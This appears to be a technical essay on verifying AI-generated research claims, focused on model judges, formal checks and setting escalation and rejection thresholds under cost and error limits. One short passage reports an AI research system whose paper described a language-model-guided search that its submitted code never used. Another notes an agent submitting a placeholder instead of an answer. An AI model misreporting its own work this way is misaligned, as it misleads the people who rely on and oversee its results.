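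For empirical claims, *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that runs a paper's code to obtain new evidence and can mark a claim "Unverified" if the evidence is inconclusive. Recomputing a statistic is easier than establishing what it means. Eigner and colleagues point out that if two independent statistics programs give the same number, the calculation is right for those data and that analysis plan, but the plan may still be wrong.

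Law mixes exact rules with judgement. *Counting by the Book* (2026) used Lean to verify Alaska's procedure for counting ranked-choice votes, and AI models helped to write the proofs. The researchers wrote or reviewed all the major definitions and theorem statements, because people still had to judge what to formalise and whether a definition captured the intended property.

### Dividing one output between solver, model and human

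A proposal from October 2026 applies the rule within a single kind of output. An argument graph represents the statements in a text as points, with links showing which statements support or attack which others. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, would check an AI-generated graph in up to five stages:

1. A program checks the structure, including missing fields, links that lead nowhere and circular support, and confirms that every statement occurs in the text.
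2. A solver translates the graph into a formal theory of argument and works out whether the main claim survives the attacks on it. It blocks a graph that it can't evaluate, and flags one whose main claim is defeated or undecided.
3. A model judges whether the graph fits the meaning of the text.
4. If the system is uncertain, several models debate the question.
5. A human decides whatever the debate leaves open.

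The experiments compared a model with the program only at the first stage. Bąba and Chudziak took 112 short texts with human-annotated graphs and made 404 faulty copies, each with one structural defect. Gemini 3.7 Flash checked each copy three times and found 96% to 100% of each type of defect in at least one run. But it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for 6.2% of them its verdict changed between identical runs. It objected to 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained an exception (a premise that blocks an argument if it is true), compared with 5.6% of those that didn't. In some cases it had mistaken the exception for support. Each check took the model almost three seconds, compared with about a thousandth of a second for the program.

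The test included only defects that the program detected as intended, so the program's perfect score isn't evidence. The experiment does show that a model can find nearly all structural defects and still be a poor first check, because it would send about one correct graph in ten back for needless repair. The graphs had only three to ten points each. The solver, debate and human stages are supported only by argument so far, and the study doesn't measure how reliable the model is on the questions of meaning that the proposal reserves for it.

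Another test showed that errors can get through when nobody has assigned a property to a verifier. The required format left the type of each argument as free text, and in 24 of 112 generated graphs the model filled in types that don't exist in the intended classification. The program had no list of valid types to check against, and a model reviewer would have had no criterion to apply.

Afoud and Wu separate programs from models more sharply. They call VReAct's deterministic tests "gates" and use "judge" for a model asked one question that no gate can answer, such as whether the retrieved evidence implies the answer.

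In practice, some checks can move from a model judge to a formal gate. The only correction a judge made in their pilot was to catch a placeholder that the agent had submitted instead of an answer, and three lines of code were then enough to make a gate for it. They suggest running a judge during development, turning whatever it repeatedly catches into gates, and keeping it afterwards for questions of meaning. The judge's question also has to be one that a good output can satisfy. A second judge rejected all five plans it saw, repeatedly objecting that the plan didn't guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same, which no plan could do because that depends on what the search finds.

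In the pilot, agents with gates but no planner answered eight of ten questions, and agents without gates answered none. The versions with gates also stopped the agent from repeating the same action, which may explain much of the difference, so we can't tell from the pilot how much the gates helped overall.

Formal tools can also check part of ordinary reasoning. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a model's reasoning into logic. Suppose a document says that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit. The model reasons that Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, is at most 18 in 2023 and therefore qualifies. To derive Charlie's age from his birth year, a solver needs the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. One model call supplies this premise, and a model judge decides whether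 it is acceptable common sense. If a premise comes from the document, the judge decides whether the document supports it. The solver then checks that the step follows. A step fails if it contradicts what came before, if no acceptable premises support it, or if the system can't translate it.

| Type of question | Answers whose every step passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
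|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

The first column gives a minimum for VeriCoT's coverage, because it leaves out answers where the system reached a verdict by finding a contradiction. VeriCoT fully approves fewer than half of the puzzle answers and fewer than one in six of the tax answers. A pass is strong evidence that a puzzle answer is correct, but it adds little on the biomedical questions, where 81.4% of all answers were correct. These results come from an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a current one could probably translate more.

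*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model is still reasoning and makes it rewrite steps that fail. On one set of logic problems, the share of steps left unverified fell from 34–76%, depending on the model, to 17–32%. Steps that are easier to verify don't necessarily lead to better answers, though. For Gemini 2.5, the unverified share fell from 76% to 28%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 79.3% to 77.6%.

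### The scheduling report, claim by claim

The AI-written scheduling report contains a theorem, a program, a citation and a statement about importance.

Suppose a report includes a theorem that a scheduling algorithm never takes more than twice the shortest possible time. A model writes the formal statement, and a program tests it on small cases. Even if Lean accepts the proof, "shortest possible time" may not mean the same thing in Lean as it does in the report. If the definition considered only schedules that use a single machine, almost any sensible algorithm would satisfy the theorem. A test with two equal jobs and two machines would expose that mistake, because the shortest time should be the length of one job. An expert needs to read the definitions to catch subtler mistakes, such as one about whether a job may stop on one machine and resume on another.

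A test suite checks the scheduling program. For a handful of jobs, the suite can find the shortest schedule by trying every possibility. It can't do this for thousands of jobs, but no schedule can be shorter than the longest job, or than the total work divided by the number of machines. The suite therefore accepts any schedule up to twice as long as the larger of those two figures. Passing doesn't show how the program behaves on untried inputs, or whether users need something the tests ignore, such as deadlines.

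A database lookup confirms that the cited paper exists, and a model judge receives the passage containing the lemma. The judge could easily accept the citation even if the lemma covers only identical machines and the report applies it to machines of different speeds, because the topic and most of the wording match. Someone has to compare the conditions one by one, and a specialist may also know of an earlier paper that proved the lemma.

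The claim that the result is an important advance includes the factual claim that no earlier algorithm has an equally good guarantee. A search can refute the factual claim by finding such an algorithm, but finding none doesn't prove it. Several experts should judge whether the advance is important.

These four claims leave out a fifth, that the program implements the algorithm in the theorem. The theorem could be true and the program could pass every test even if the theorem were about a different algorithm. Meng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in one of ScientistOne's own papers, which described a search guided by a language model although the submitted code never called one. A model judge can compare the description with the code. If the guarantee matters enough, someone can instead prove in Lean that the program itself meets the time limit, and then the program doesn't need to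 implement the theorem's algorithm.

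## Setting the escalation threshold from costs and error limits

A model judge checks the citation in the scheduling report against the older paper and returns "supported" with a confidence of 0.93. The user's escalation threshold determines whether a specialist should also check the lemma. The user can set that threshold by comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a review, or by deciding what share of wrong verdicts is tolerable and finding a threshold that keeps errors below it.

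### The cost rule

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the cost approach to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Chow let a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for a wrong answer. The classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure, because at exactly 80% the expected penalty for answering is also 0.2.

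In verification, the price of declining has two parts, since an expert charges for the review and may also get it wrong. Let *c* be the probability that the judge's verdict is right, *L* the loss from a wrong verdict, *h* the cost of a review and *e* the probability that the expert errs on this case. Accepting the judge's verdict loses *L*(1 − *c*) on average. Escalating costs *h* for certain, plus *Le* on average. The user should therefore escalate when

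*L*(1 − *c*) > *h* + *Le*, which is the same as *c* < 1 − *h*/*L* − *e*.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs $500, a review costs $20 and the expert errs 5% of the time. The threshold is 1 − 20/500 − 0.05 = 0.91, so the citation verdict at 0.93 stands. Accepting it costs $35 on average, compared with $45 for a review, including the expert's mistakes. If experts never erred, the threshold would be 0.96 and the specialist should check the lemma, so users who ignore expert error will send experts too many questions.

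*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that an optimal rule for two classifiers in sequence is to pass a case on exactly when the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of using it, expressed as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. Confidence in a yes/no verdict can't sensibly fall below 0.5, so a second opinion can improve the chance of being right by at most 0.5, and a $20 review is never worth buying when a mistake costs $40 or less.

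The two kinds of mistake often have different costs. Suppose that accepting a bad citation costs $500, but rejecting a good one costs only $100 because the author can supply another. Suppose also that the expert errs on 5% of good citations and 5% of bad ones. The same comparison of expected losses then gives a threshold of about 0.95 for a verdict of "supported" and about 0.63 for "unsupported". The second is lower because a mistaken rejection costs less, and because an expert who reviews a rejected citation might wrongly accept it.

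### Which expert error rate to use

In the formula, *e* is the expert's error rate on the cases the judge escalates. These are often the hardest, and cases that are hard for a model can also be hard for people.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, had three to five people compare each of 600 pairs of chatbot answers. An average of 90.2% of the raters agreed with the majority on pairs that AI judges had decided confidently, compared with 81.5% on pairs that the judges had declined to decide. If a vote against the majority counts as an error, *e* nearly doubles, from about 0.10 to 0.19, and the threshold falls from 0.86 to 0.78 with the costs above. These were judgements of taste, where a minority vote needn't be a mistake, so the exact figures wouldn't apply to theorems or citations.

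Testing experts on an ordinary mix of claims will therefore usually underestimate *e*. A better estimate comes from giving some of the escalated cases to a second panel, or from checking the experts' answers once the truth is known. Experts may make even more errors if they see the judge's verdict first.

The expert's error rate also varies among the escalated cases. Accepting a verdict with a confidence of 0.55 loses $225 on average. If the expert errs on 30% of such cases, escalation costs $170 and is worthwhile. If the expert is nearly guessing and errs on 45%, escalation costs $245, more than accepting the verdict without review. Reporting such a question as unresolved would be more honest than accepting either verdict.

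A single confidence threshold can't distinguish these two situations. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that it works perfectly if the second verifier is equally reliable on every case. More generally, it works if ranking cases by the judge's doubt gives the same order as ranking them by the benefit of escalating. It can fail badly when the second verifier is a specialist. An algebraist who receives every doubtful claim will also receive doubtful claims about statistics, and may do worse on them than the judge did. To address this, Jitkrittum and colleagues tested training a small model to predict the benefit of escalating each case and setting the threshold on that prediction.

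### Confidence scores from model judges

The cost rule treats *c* as a probability, but a judge's confidence score may not be an accurate probability estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

The simplest confidence score is the probability the model assigns to the label it outputs. Another is the number the model outputs when prompted for its confidence. Jung and colleagues found both overconfident and devised an alternative called simulated annotators. They put a few of one human rater's past choices (typically five) into the prompt and have the judge predict that rater's next choice. They repeat this for five raters and average the probabilities. When the simulated raters disagree, the average is close to 0.5.

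The table shows their results for GPT-4-turbo on a set of chatbot answers. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence score | Calibration gap | Ranking score |
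|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Number stated by the model | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

When a judge has to pick the better of two answers, swapping their order helps show whether to trust its verdict. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. A judge that gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first averages 0.5, which correctly marks its verdict as worthless. With Qwen2.5-14B on one benchmark, this method's ranking score was 0.78, compared with 0.70 for a single order and 0.45 for the confidence the judge stated as a number. Asking the same judge five times and counting votes made its verdicts more accurate, but in five of six tests the vote count was no better than chance at identifying the wrong ones. Order-swapping can't be used on a single claim, such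 as a citation, because there is no second answer to swap it with.

These are old models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a label and probabilities. JEV was less accurate than GPT-6 overall, but its confidence was more informative. On answer pairs, 12–21% of JEV's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25–41% of GPT-6's. JEV's ranking score was 0.84 when both answers were written in the same style and 0.76 when the wrong one was more elaborate. On long prose with no reference text, every model judge performed close to chance but was still confident.

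Labelled examples can correct poor calibration. If verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right 85% of the time, the user can put 0.85 into the formula. A poor ranking score is a worse problem, because adjusting the confidence values won't separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

### The risk–coverage curve

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is high enough. Each confidence threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk, and the risk–coverage curve plots these pairs for every threshold. The table shows four points on an invented curve for 1,000 verdicts. The total cost again assumes $500 per wrong verdict, $20 per review and an expert error rate of 5%.

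| Accept at or above | Coverage | Wrong verdicts accepted | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | $31,000 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 22 | 3.7% | $29,000 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 52 | 6.5% | $35,000 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 120 | 12.0% | $60,000 |

The cheapest of the four thresholds is 0.90, close to the 0.91 from the formula. Lowering it to 0.80 would add 200 accepted verdicts, 30 of them (15%) wrong. Accepting one of these added verdicts costs $75 on average, while escalating it costs $45. This loss is not visible in the selective risk of 6.5%, which averages the added verdicts with 600 safer ones.

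Chow had already found this relation between the curve and the threshold. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that on a plot of overall errors against the share of cases declined, the slope at each point equals the rejection threshold, the probability of error above which the classifier declines. In the table, escalating 200 more cases removes 30 accepted errors, a slope of 0.15.

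A user who sets an error limit of 7% and takes as much coverage as it allows would choose the 0.80 threshold from this table and pay $6,000 more than necessary. That choice would make sense only if a wrong verdict cost $200 or less. Still, many users can't say what a wrong theorem in a database costs, and a limit such as "at most 5% of accepted verdicts may be wrong" is easier to agree on. A regulator or client may also impose an error limit.

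### Meeting an error limit with stated probability

To find a threshold that meets an error limit, the user needs labelled examples (cases with known answers). Choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the examples within the limit is unreliable, because their error rate will be right at the limit and sampling luck will often put the true rate above it. When Jung and colleagues chose thresholds this way for GPT-4-turbo on pairs of summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with human raters, they reached the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

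The remedy is to leave a margin for chance. Suppose 100 labelled verdicts are above a threshold and two are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but if the true rate were 5.2%, two or fewer errors would turn up 10% of the time. The 90% upper bound is therefore 5.2%, which narrowly fails a 5% limit. With no errors, 45 accepted verdicts would be enough to pass. With seven errors, it would take 234 accepted verdicts, an observed error rate of 3%.

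*Trust or Escalate*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, built a full procedure for model judges on this idea. In the test on summaries it went as follows:

1. The researchers took 500 labelled pairs and chose a limit of 10% disagreement with the human majority, to hold with a probability of at least 90%.
2. The cheapest judge, Mistral-7B, gave a verdict on every pair, with a confidence score from simulated annotators.
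3. Starting from a very strict threshold, they computed the upper bound on the error rate, loosened the threshold a little and repeated. They stopped when the bound exceeded the limit and kept the last threshold that had passed.
4. They set aside the labelled pairs that Mistral-7B would settle and calibrated GPT-3.5-turbo on the rest, then GPT-4-turbo on whatever remained.
5. A new pair goes to the three judges in the same order until one is confident enough. If none is, the pair gets no verdict.

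Testing many thresholds would normally make it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. The fixed order in step 3 prevents this, because the procedure can select a bad threshold only if the strictest bad one passes first, which happens with probability at most the chance of failure the user allowed. But the order has to begin at a threshold that accepts enough examples. With only ten accepted and no errors among them, the upper bound on the error rate is still 21%.

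In a cascade of three judges, each gets a third of the allowed 10% chance of failure, so the chance that at least one exceeds the error limit is at most 10%. If all three stay within the limit, the cascade does too, because its error rate is a weighted average of theirs.

The cascade met the target in 90.8% of splits, almost exactly as designed, and settled 55.7% of the pairs. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo gave more than half of those verdicts. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement, the cascade settled 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91.0% of splits. GPT-4 agreed with people on only about 78% of these pairs when it judged all of them.

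The savings depend on the confidence score. With five simulated annotators per judge, the cascade on chatbot answers cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per pair. With one annotator per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only to 60.9%. In another test by Jung and colleagues, a cascade without GPT-4 and with an easier target of 80% settled 68.3% of pairs for about an eighth of the GPT-4 cost.

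### A limit that holds only on average

Upper bounds leave a wide margin, which reduces coverage. SCOPE, presented at ICML in 2026, uses a smaller margin. It keeps a running total over the labelled examples. With an error limit of 10%, each correct accepted verdict adds 0.1 and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. SCOPE then chooses the loosest threshold at which the total is at least 1. If that threshold accepts 100 labelled verdicts, up to nine can be wrong, whereas a 90% upper bound would allow only five.

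In return, SCOPE has a weaker guarantee, which covers only the error rate averaged over all the labelled samples a user might have drawn. The threshold set from any single sample can produce an error rate above the limit. With one specialised judge, the error rate averaged 9.8% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

Even the average guarantee is too strong as stated. Suppose a judge errs on 12% of cases and its confidence is unrelated to its errors. The accepted verdicts then have a 12% error rate at every threshold. SCOPE's test still passes whenever the ten most confident labelled verdicts are all correct, which happens 28% of the time. The proof wrongly treats a new case as interchangeable with the labelled ones, even though the threshold was chosen to fit only the labelled ones.

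Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains that the standard proof for this family of methods needs a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk can rise, because a stricter threshold may discard mostly correct verdicts. Angelopoulos gives a corrected bound for selective prediction, which adds a term to the limit. The term is small if removing one labelled example barely moves the threshold, as tends to happen when confidence ranks verdicts well. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, bound the excess over the limit. Their bound is proportional to √(log *m* / *n*), where *m* is the number of thresholds tried and *n* is the number of labelled examples. Quadrupling the labels therefore halves the bound, while trying 10,000 thresholds instead of 100 raises it by only about 40%.

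SCOPE did well in the SCOPE paper's own experiments, where the judges' confidence was informative. With the error limit set at 10%, average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four main judges on all three main benchmarks. Coverage ranged from 25% for a small judge on a hard benchmark to 98% for a larger one on an easy benchmark. About 200 labelled examples gave most of the coverage that 1,000 did.

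Badshah and colleagues also report up to 3.2 times the coverage of *Trust or Escalate*. Part of that advantage comes from the weaker guarantee, and part comes from comparing against a version of simulated annotators that counted five votes and so could produce only three levels of confidence. Jung and colleagues' main version averages probabilities, which gives a much finer scale.

### Searching for evidence before escalating

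When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, a web search could be cheaper than an expert. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this idea to judging answers to factual questions. The judge first decides, without search results, whether an answer is correct. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it receives the top three search results and judges again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it gives no verdict and flags the case for a person, though the study had no human reviewers.

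At an error limit of 20%, the judge Qwen3-8B settled 7% of cases from memory and 82% with the search step on one set of questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the figures were 5% and 74%. When the judge reviewed its own verdict without new evidence, it settled only 7%. But it settled 57% when the second pass used the search prompt with no results in it, so the prompt's wording seems to explain much of the gain on those questions. Search also made the judge less certain in 14–29% of cases, so the second threshold is necessary.

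The guarantee has a gap here too. It holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the study searched through a very large number of pairs and picked the one with the most coverage. Correcting for the search restores the proof at a heavy price:

| Question set | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |
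| Natural Questions | 82% | 5% |

The researchers consider the correction far too cautious because neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same cases. They are probably right, and average error stayed within the limit without the correction. A user who needs the formal guarantee could choose a short list of threshold pairs before looking at the labels, so the correction would have far fewer pairs to cover.

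### New cases and imperfect labels

All these procedures assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by calibrating SCOPE on one benchmark and applying it to another. Thresholds set on an easy benchmark led to error rates of up to 20.3% on a harder one, twice the limit. When SCOPE was calibrated on a harder benchmark and applied to an easier one, error rates were as low as 3.5%, which means the judge declined many cases it could have settled.

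Smaller changes can be harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots, tested on answers from others, and still met the target at least 90% of the time. In the search study, fewer than half of the top web results were the same after three months, but errors stayed within the limit. A new model, a new kind of question or a new judge is still a good reason to label a fresh sample.

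The labels may be wrong. *Trust or Escalate* and SCOPE count a verdict as correct if it agrees with human raters about which answer is better. In the search study, another AI model decided whether each answer matched the reference. Replacing that model with exact text matching cut one judge's coverage on Natural Questions from 56% to zero at a 15% error limit, because correct answers that were worded differently counted as wrong.

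Random labelling mistakes mostly reduce coverage. When SCOPE flipped 5% of the labels at random, average error against the true labels fell to about 5%, and one judge's coverage fell from 55% to 15%. Mistakes that the raters and the judge share are more dangerous. If both miss that a lemma lacks a condition, the calibration counts the judge's verdict as correct and may lower the threshold as a result.

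### What one error limit can hide

A limit on all accepted verdicts together doesn't apply to each kind of claim. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 verdicts, 900 about numbers and 100 about citations. It is wrong on 27 of the numbers and 20 of the citations:

| Kind of claim | Accepted verdicts | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 900 | 27 | 3.0% |
| Citations | 100 | 20 | 20.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 47 | 4.7% |

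The judge meets a 5% limit on overall error, but one in five of its citation verdicts is wrong. The guarantee would not protect someone who reads the report for its references.

The limit also allows a judge that accepts everything. If 95% of incoming claims are correct, such a judge meets a 5% limit with full coverage, so the user has to limit the false acceptance rate as well.

Li and colleagues' results support setting a separate threshold for each kind of claim. They calibrated a cascade in which JEV settles the cases it is confident about and GPT-6 settles the rest. When they used about 100 labels and chose the threshold from the raw accuracy estimate, the cascade had about a 45% chance of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy. Using a cautious lower bound on accuracy cut that chance to about 5%, and setting separate thresholds for each type of task cut it to under 1%. In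 a live test on two new types of task, with 100 labels each, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it had to escalate 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of GPT-6's fee. On an easier benchmark, with an earlier threshold, it had escalated 25%.

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of claim multiplies the number of labels needed. If the judge is wrong on 3% of the verdicts it accepts, certifying a 5% limit takes about 234 accepted examples for each kind, or nearly 1,900 for the eight kinds in the table of claims and verifiers. Rare kinds need many more labels if claims are sampled at random. If one claim in ten is a citation and the judge accepts 60% of citations, finding 234 accepted citations means labelling about 3,900 claims. Sampling only citations reduces this to 390.

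Labeling those 390 citations at $20 each costs $7,800. Sending every citation in a batch of 100 to a specialist would cost $2,000. With a calibrated threshold, the specialist would see only 40 of them, for $800. The savings would cover the cost of calibration after seven batches, provided that neither the judge nor the system writing the citations had changed by then.

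## Setting the threshold when expert time is scarce

The cost rule assumes that a user can always buy another review. In research mathematics, only a few people may be able to judge a particular proof, and their time is limited. Feng and colleagues, for example, graded 200 of their AI agent's answers to Erdős problems and found 13 that solved the intended problem, so each useful answer took about 15 reviews.

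Those 13 answers are about 2% of the agent's 700 attempts. When valid candidates are this rare, a verifier that rejects everything can score higher on accuracy than a more useful one. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are valid, rejecting everything is right 98% of the time. A verifier that keeps 19 of the 20 and rejects 70% of the invalid candidates is right 70.5% of the time, but it cuts the number of candidates the experts must check from 1,000 to 313 and loses one valid candidate.

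### Reviews per valid solution

Nie and colleagues call their goal one-sided verification. The user caps the false rejection rate *F*, for example at 5%, and then picks the verifier and threshold with the highest *T*, the share of invalid candidates rejected.

If *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, the number of expert reviews for each valid solution kept is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*) / (*p*(1 − *F*))

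The 1 is the review of the valid solution, and the fraction is the number of invalid candidates that get through for each valid one.

Nie and colleagues tested the model GPT-OSS-120B on Putnam100, a set of 108 solutions to problems from a university mathematics competition. With false rejections limited to 5%, a vote over 16 judgments of each whole solution rejected 38.4% of the invalid solutions. Their own method, OSVerify, rejected 70.4%, and a version with extra training rejected 89.6%. The table shows what these rates would mean for experts at three values of *p*. These values are assumed rather than taken from Putnam100, where nearly half the solutions are valid, but 2% is close to what Feng and colleagues found.

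| Method | Invalid candidates rejected | Reviews per valid solution, *p* = 10% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0% | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Voting | 38.4% | 7 | 33 | 325 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 4 | 16 | 156 |
| OSVerify with training | 89.6% | 2 | 6 | 56 |

At *p* = 2%, 100 reviews would yield about three valid solutions with voting, six with OSVerify and 16 with the trained version. When valid candidates are rare, the workload is roughly proportional to the share of invalid candidates that get through. Raising *T* from 90% to 95% would therefore nearly halve the workload.

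The value of *p* depends on the model and the problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the released results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes these as purported progress on 372 problems. If most of the results hold up, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. A change in *p* alone changes the experts' workload but not the threshold, because neither *F* nor *T* depends on *p*.

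One-sided verification limits false rejections but not the number of reviews, so it can be the wrong goal when experts can review only a fixed number of candidates. If they can review 100 of the 1,000 candidates, OSVerify would pass about 309, and 100 of those chosen at random would include about six valid solutions. A hypothetical, much stricter threshold that rejects 99% of the invalid candidates and half of the valid ones would pass only 20, 10 of them valid. The experts would then find more solutions with a fifth as many reviews. When the number of reviews is fixed, it is better to start with the candidates the verifier rates least suspicious and continue until time runs out. A limit on false rejections makes more sense if experts can eventually review everything that passes, or if losing the solution to a particular problem would be very harmful.

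The formula also counts all reviews equally. In the Erdős project, mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed the pool to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined carefully. The longest step was checking whether correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question. A verifier that removes invalid candidates mostly eliminates the quicker reviews, so it may save a smaller share of hours than of reviews.

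### Separating the search for errors from the check

OSVerify uses the idea that it is easier to check whether a particular step is wrong than to find the wrong step in a long proof. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and then splits each part again, unless it is already simple enough.
2. The model lists possible errors in the whole solution and in each part. It sees the full problem and solution every time, so it doesn't lose the context.
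3. A validator, usually the same model with a different prompt, examines one proposed error at a time. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats the judgment 16 times.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches the threshold.

It's acceptable for the search to raise many false alarms because the validator should dismiss them. A judge that assesses the whole solution has to do both jobs at once, and taking more votes from it doesn't help much. Going from 16 votes to 64 left the share of invalid Putnam100 solutions rejected at about 40%.

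Nie and colleagues tested whether a specific error is easier to judge than a whole solution, using FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to research-level problems. GPT-OSS-120B's ranking score (AUROC) was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors, using error labels from another AI model, GPT-6 Astra. These results support the idea, but they don't show that OSVerify ranks whole solutions with an AUROC of 0.90, because its validator can't catch an error that the search misses. With false rejections limited to 5%, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the invalid solutions in this set, compared with 35.9% for voting.

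The main results also benefit from thresholds chosen on the test solutions themselves. In a more realistic test, the researchers set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, aiming for at most 5% false rejections with 90% confidence. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid test solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting couldn't reject anything, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received all 16 votes for rejection. OSVerify's advantage was larger here than in the main results.

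Setting the threshold this way requires only valid solutions, but at least 45 of them for a 5% limit at this confidence. If 2% of new candidates are valid, experts would need to review about 2,250 to find 45. Nie and colleagues instead used official competition solutions, which may be easier to recognise as valid than an AI-written proof of a new theorem. All the valid solutions in Putnam100 are official and all the invalid ones are AI-written, so differences in style could also have helped OSVerify tell them apart. But on Hard2Verify, where AI models wrote all 200 solutions, OSVerify also beat voting, by 84.7% to 69.2%.

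A few wrong labels can distort the false rejection rate when there are few valid solutions. Experts originally labelled 42 of the Hard2Verify solutions as valid, but the researchers rechecked them and found that five were invalid. A verifier that correctly rejected only those five of the 42 would have had a false rejection rate of 12% under the old labels.

The researchers used older, weaker models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini, because the newest ones might solve the competition problems. A weaker model better approximates a strong model facing a research problem it can't solve. This is a reasonable substitute, but OSVerify's benefit depends on the model and the problems. With GPT-5-mini, OSVerify raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 58.1% to 82.9% on Putnam100, but only from 82.9% to 85.7% on Hard2Verify.

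For research papers, the team switched to frontier models. OSVerify found confirmed mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints, but correcting them did not change the papers' main conclusions. A filter that rejected papers for any such mistake would have discarded all 11, even though their main results were correct. The user therefore has to decide what counts as valid. For FirstProof-Eval, the validator is instructed to accept an expert-level proof sketch, while for Hard2Verify it is instructed to treat a missing nontrivial argument as a substantial error.

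OSVerify also found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. In another project, it passed proofs of three open statements in the Langlands program, a large area of modern number theory, and experts later confirmed the proofs. These cases show that the method can be useful in research, but they don't measure its error rates there.

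### Auditing the claims that nobody reviewed

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) how he and his colleagues searched arXiv preprints for errors. They had GPT-6.1 Sol look for counterexamples to the papers' main theorems, and then verified each counterexample. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from the next two months.

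Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also suggests that newer papers contain more AI-written arguments, in which a model may have more trouble finding errors. The reported rates don't show whether the papers have improved or the checker has become less effective. Experts could find out by reviewing a random sample of the papers in which the model found no errors.

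Every cascade can have undetected errors among the answers that experts don't check. The Erdős project found 13 useful answers, but there could be one more, or another 13, among the 488 that the verifier rejected and nobody graded. If a judge's confident verdicts are final, both its acceptances and its rejections need an audit.

Auditing rejected candidates is difficult when valid ones are rare. In the example with 20 valid solutions among 1,000 candidates, OSVerify rejects about 691, including one valid solution. If experts review 100 of the 691 at random, they will probably find no valid solution. But finding none wouldn't rule out, at 95% confidence, as many as 18 valid solutions among the 691, almost as many as the 19 OSVerify kept. An article on the legal news site JD Supra describes the same difficulty in searches for relevant documents. In its example, if 1% of the collection were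 relevant, a random sample of 383 documents would contain only about four relevant ones.

Running known valid solutions through the verifier gives an estimate of the false rejection rate without further expert review. A small random audit of rejected candidates is still worthwhile because real candidates may include kinds of valid solution that the known ones don't. In this example, spending 20 of 100 reviews on the audit would mean that experts find about one fewer valid solution, which seems acceptable for a chance to discover that the verifier is rejecting far too many.

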